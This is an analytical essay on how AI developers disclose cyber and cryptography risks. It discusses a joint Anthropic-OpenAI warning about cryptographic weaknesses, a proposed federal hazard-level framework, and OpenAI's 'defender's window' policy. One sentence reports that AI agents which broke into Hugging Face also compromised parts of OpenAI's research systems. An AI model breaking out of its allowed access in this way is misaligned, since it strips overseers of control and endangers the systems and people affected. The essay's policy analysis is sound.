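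Senator Mark Kelly's *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have government agencies and national laboratories set hazard levels for AI, with safeguards for each level, within six months. The levels would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and would replace companies' own definitions of danger. They would be modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for germs. But a germ's danger does not depend on which other germs are available, whereas the uplift from an AI model shrinks when a free competitor catches up. The agencies would therefore have to revise the cyber levels often or leave old restrictions in place after they had stopped hindering attackers.

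### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They recommended switching to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

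| What a reader would want to know | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| Which attacker? | Nobody specific, but "American labs are not the only research labs" |
| Which task? | Exploiting mathematical weaknesses in some widely used cryptography; no algorithm named |
| Compared with what? | Nothing about how far the findings go beyond known attacks |
| At what cost? | Nothing |
| How certain? | No range or estimate; "not an immediate threat to the public" in substance |
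| Safeguards? | Restricted access to the findings, tighter security and stronger safeguards on their models |
| How soon will others have it? | No date |
| What does it do for defenders? | Gives them time to act |
| What is the remedy? | Post-quantum cryptography; both companies will switch in the first half of 2027 |

The companies left most of these questions open but answered the last one clearly, and the remedy matters most for that one. A bank can switch to post-quantum methods without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, but the hospital engineer needs a working exploit to check her patch. Withholding the attack methods therefore hinders defenders much less here than it would with an ordinary software flaw.

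Defenders are worse off if a report doesn't say what the weaknesses let an attacker do. If an attacker can read encrypted messages, switching algorithms will not protect messages the attacker has already recorded, whereas old messages are safe if the attacker can only forge signatures. An organisation that can't replace everything at once would want this information to decide which systems to replace first. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that bitcoin owners could not tell whether the findings affected the elliptic-curve mathematics behind their signatures.

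Outsiders also had no way to check how serious the weaknesses were. On 2 December the NSA had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the NSA was thinking of government secrets that must stay safe for decades and the joint statement was about the general public. The agencies could have avoided the confusion by saying whose data was in danger and when.

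Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's NCSC, provided a partial check. He said that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Whitehouse had no product to sell, so his statement is more convincing than the companies' word alone. But the NCSC had learned of the discovery from an NSA briefing, so its view was not fully independent of the American account.

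The companies also promised to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is hard to reconcile with their claim, in the same statement, that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. A university cryptographer who looks for weaknesses in order to fix them could trigger the new safeguards, and the companies did not say how they would distinguish her request from an attacker's.

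### The defender's window

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, argues more broadly for putting defenders first. It introduces a blueprint for governments that calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can give defenders an advantage before strong attack abilities become widely available. OpenAI asks governments to require AI developers, model hosts and deployers, and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants governments to get advanced AI to defenders and deal with old problems such as insecure software and poorly funded maintenance.

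This policy follows from describing both the danger of a capability and its remedy. It does not take tools away from defenders, and much of it would be worthwhile even if the window turned out not to exist. But "brief" is too vague to help a water company decide whether to replace its control system this year or next. The company needs an estimate, with a range, of when attackers will have the same tools, and it should be able to check later whether the estimate was right.

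OpenAI also has a commercial reason to emphasise defence. In *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, it commits $1 billion in subsidised access to its own security products for defenders with few resources, including water and electricity suppliers, and aims for them to use it within six months. Some of them will probably become paying customers. The offer may still do a lot of good, but a company that profits from defenders' enthusiasm should have to support its claims about defence as carefully as its claims about attack.

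Outside judges can help with this. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber produced evidence and repeatable tests for 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, and that Mozilla rated them highly severe. OpenAI supplied these figures, but Mozilla had no obvious reason to exaggerate flaws in its own browser, and anyone can check whether it released the fixes. A claim that a model "empowers defenders" is much harder to check. A useful report would also state how many false alarms the maintainers had to read, and how many of the flaws an older model would have found with the same budget.

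### Warnings that are too soft or too detailed

A report that always includes good news for defenders could make a serious danger sound manageable. Developers sometimes misjudge their own models. OpenAI says in its blueprint that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. If a model can break into such systems during a test, the report should begin with that finding.

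A report can include defenders without giving them equal space. If a model greatly helps attackers and barely helps anyone else, giving both figures will make this obvious. The defensive part can also make a warning more urgent and show readers how to act on it. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman tells companies that AI can increasingly automate parts of real attacks and also gives defenders new ways to find and fix weaknesses, but that "they need to move now".

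Some details clearly help attackers, such as exploit code, the prompts that produced it and the names of products with unpatched flaws. Most of what the invented report adds is less sensitive. A thief could not work out how to attack anything from a cost of $50 per flaw. Criminals could learn from the comparison that a free model is nearly as good as the new one, but they can also find that out by trying the free model.

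If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can write a confidential version for officials and a shorter one for the public. Officials may then act on evidence that nobody else can challenge, as they did in June. An outside reviewer who has read both versions could reduce this risk by stating publicly whether the public version is a fair summary. The members of the National Research Council's committee on encryption who had security clearances played a similar role in 1996.

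Officials may also read only the headline, and outlets can write very different headlines about the same statement. The headline on Johnson's (2026) article about the joint statement of 5 December was reassuring: *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. According to the headline on Constantin's article, the companies' AI had found the flaws behind an NSA warning. Both headlines were accurate, but a reader who saw only the first might have put off replacing old encryption, and one who saw only the second might have expected an attack.

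Developers can open a report with a sentence that is hard to misread, even though they can't choose other people's headlines. For the invented test, that sentence could be "The new model attacks known flaws slightly better than free models do, and existing patches stop all of these attacks." It includes the baseline and the remedy, and is only a few words longer than the bare claim.

Even a very good opening sentence may not persuade officials who distrust the company, as officials did in June. Researchers could fairly easily test how much the wording matters by randomly assigning officials to read either the bare claim or the full report, then asking each group what it would do about the model.
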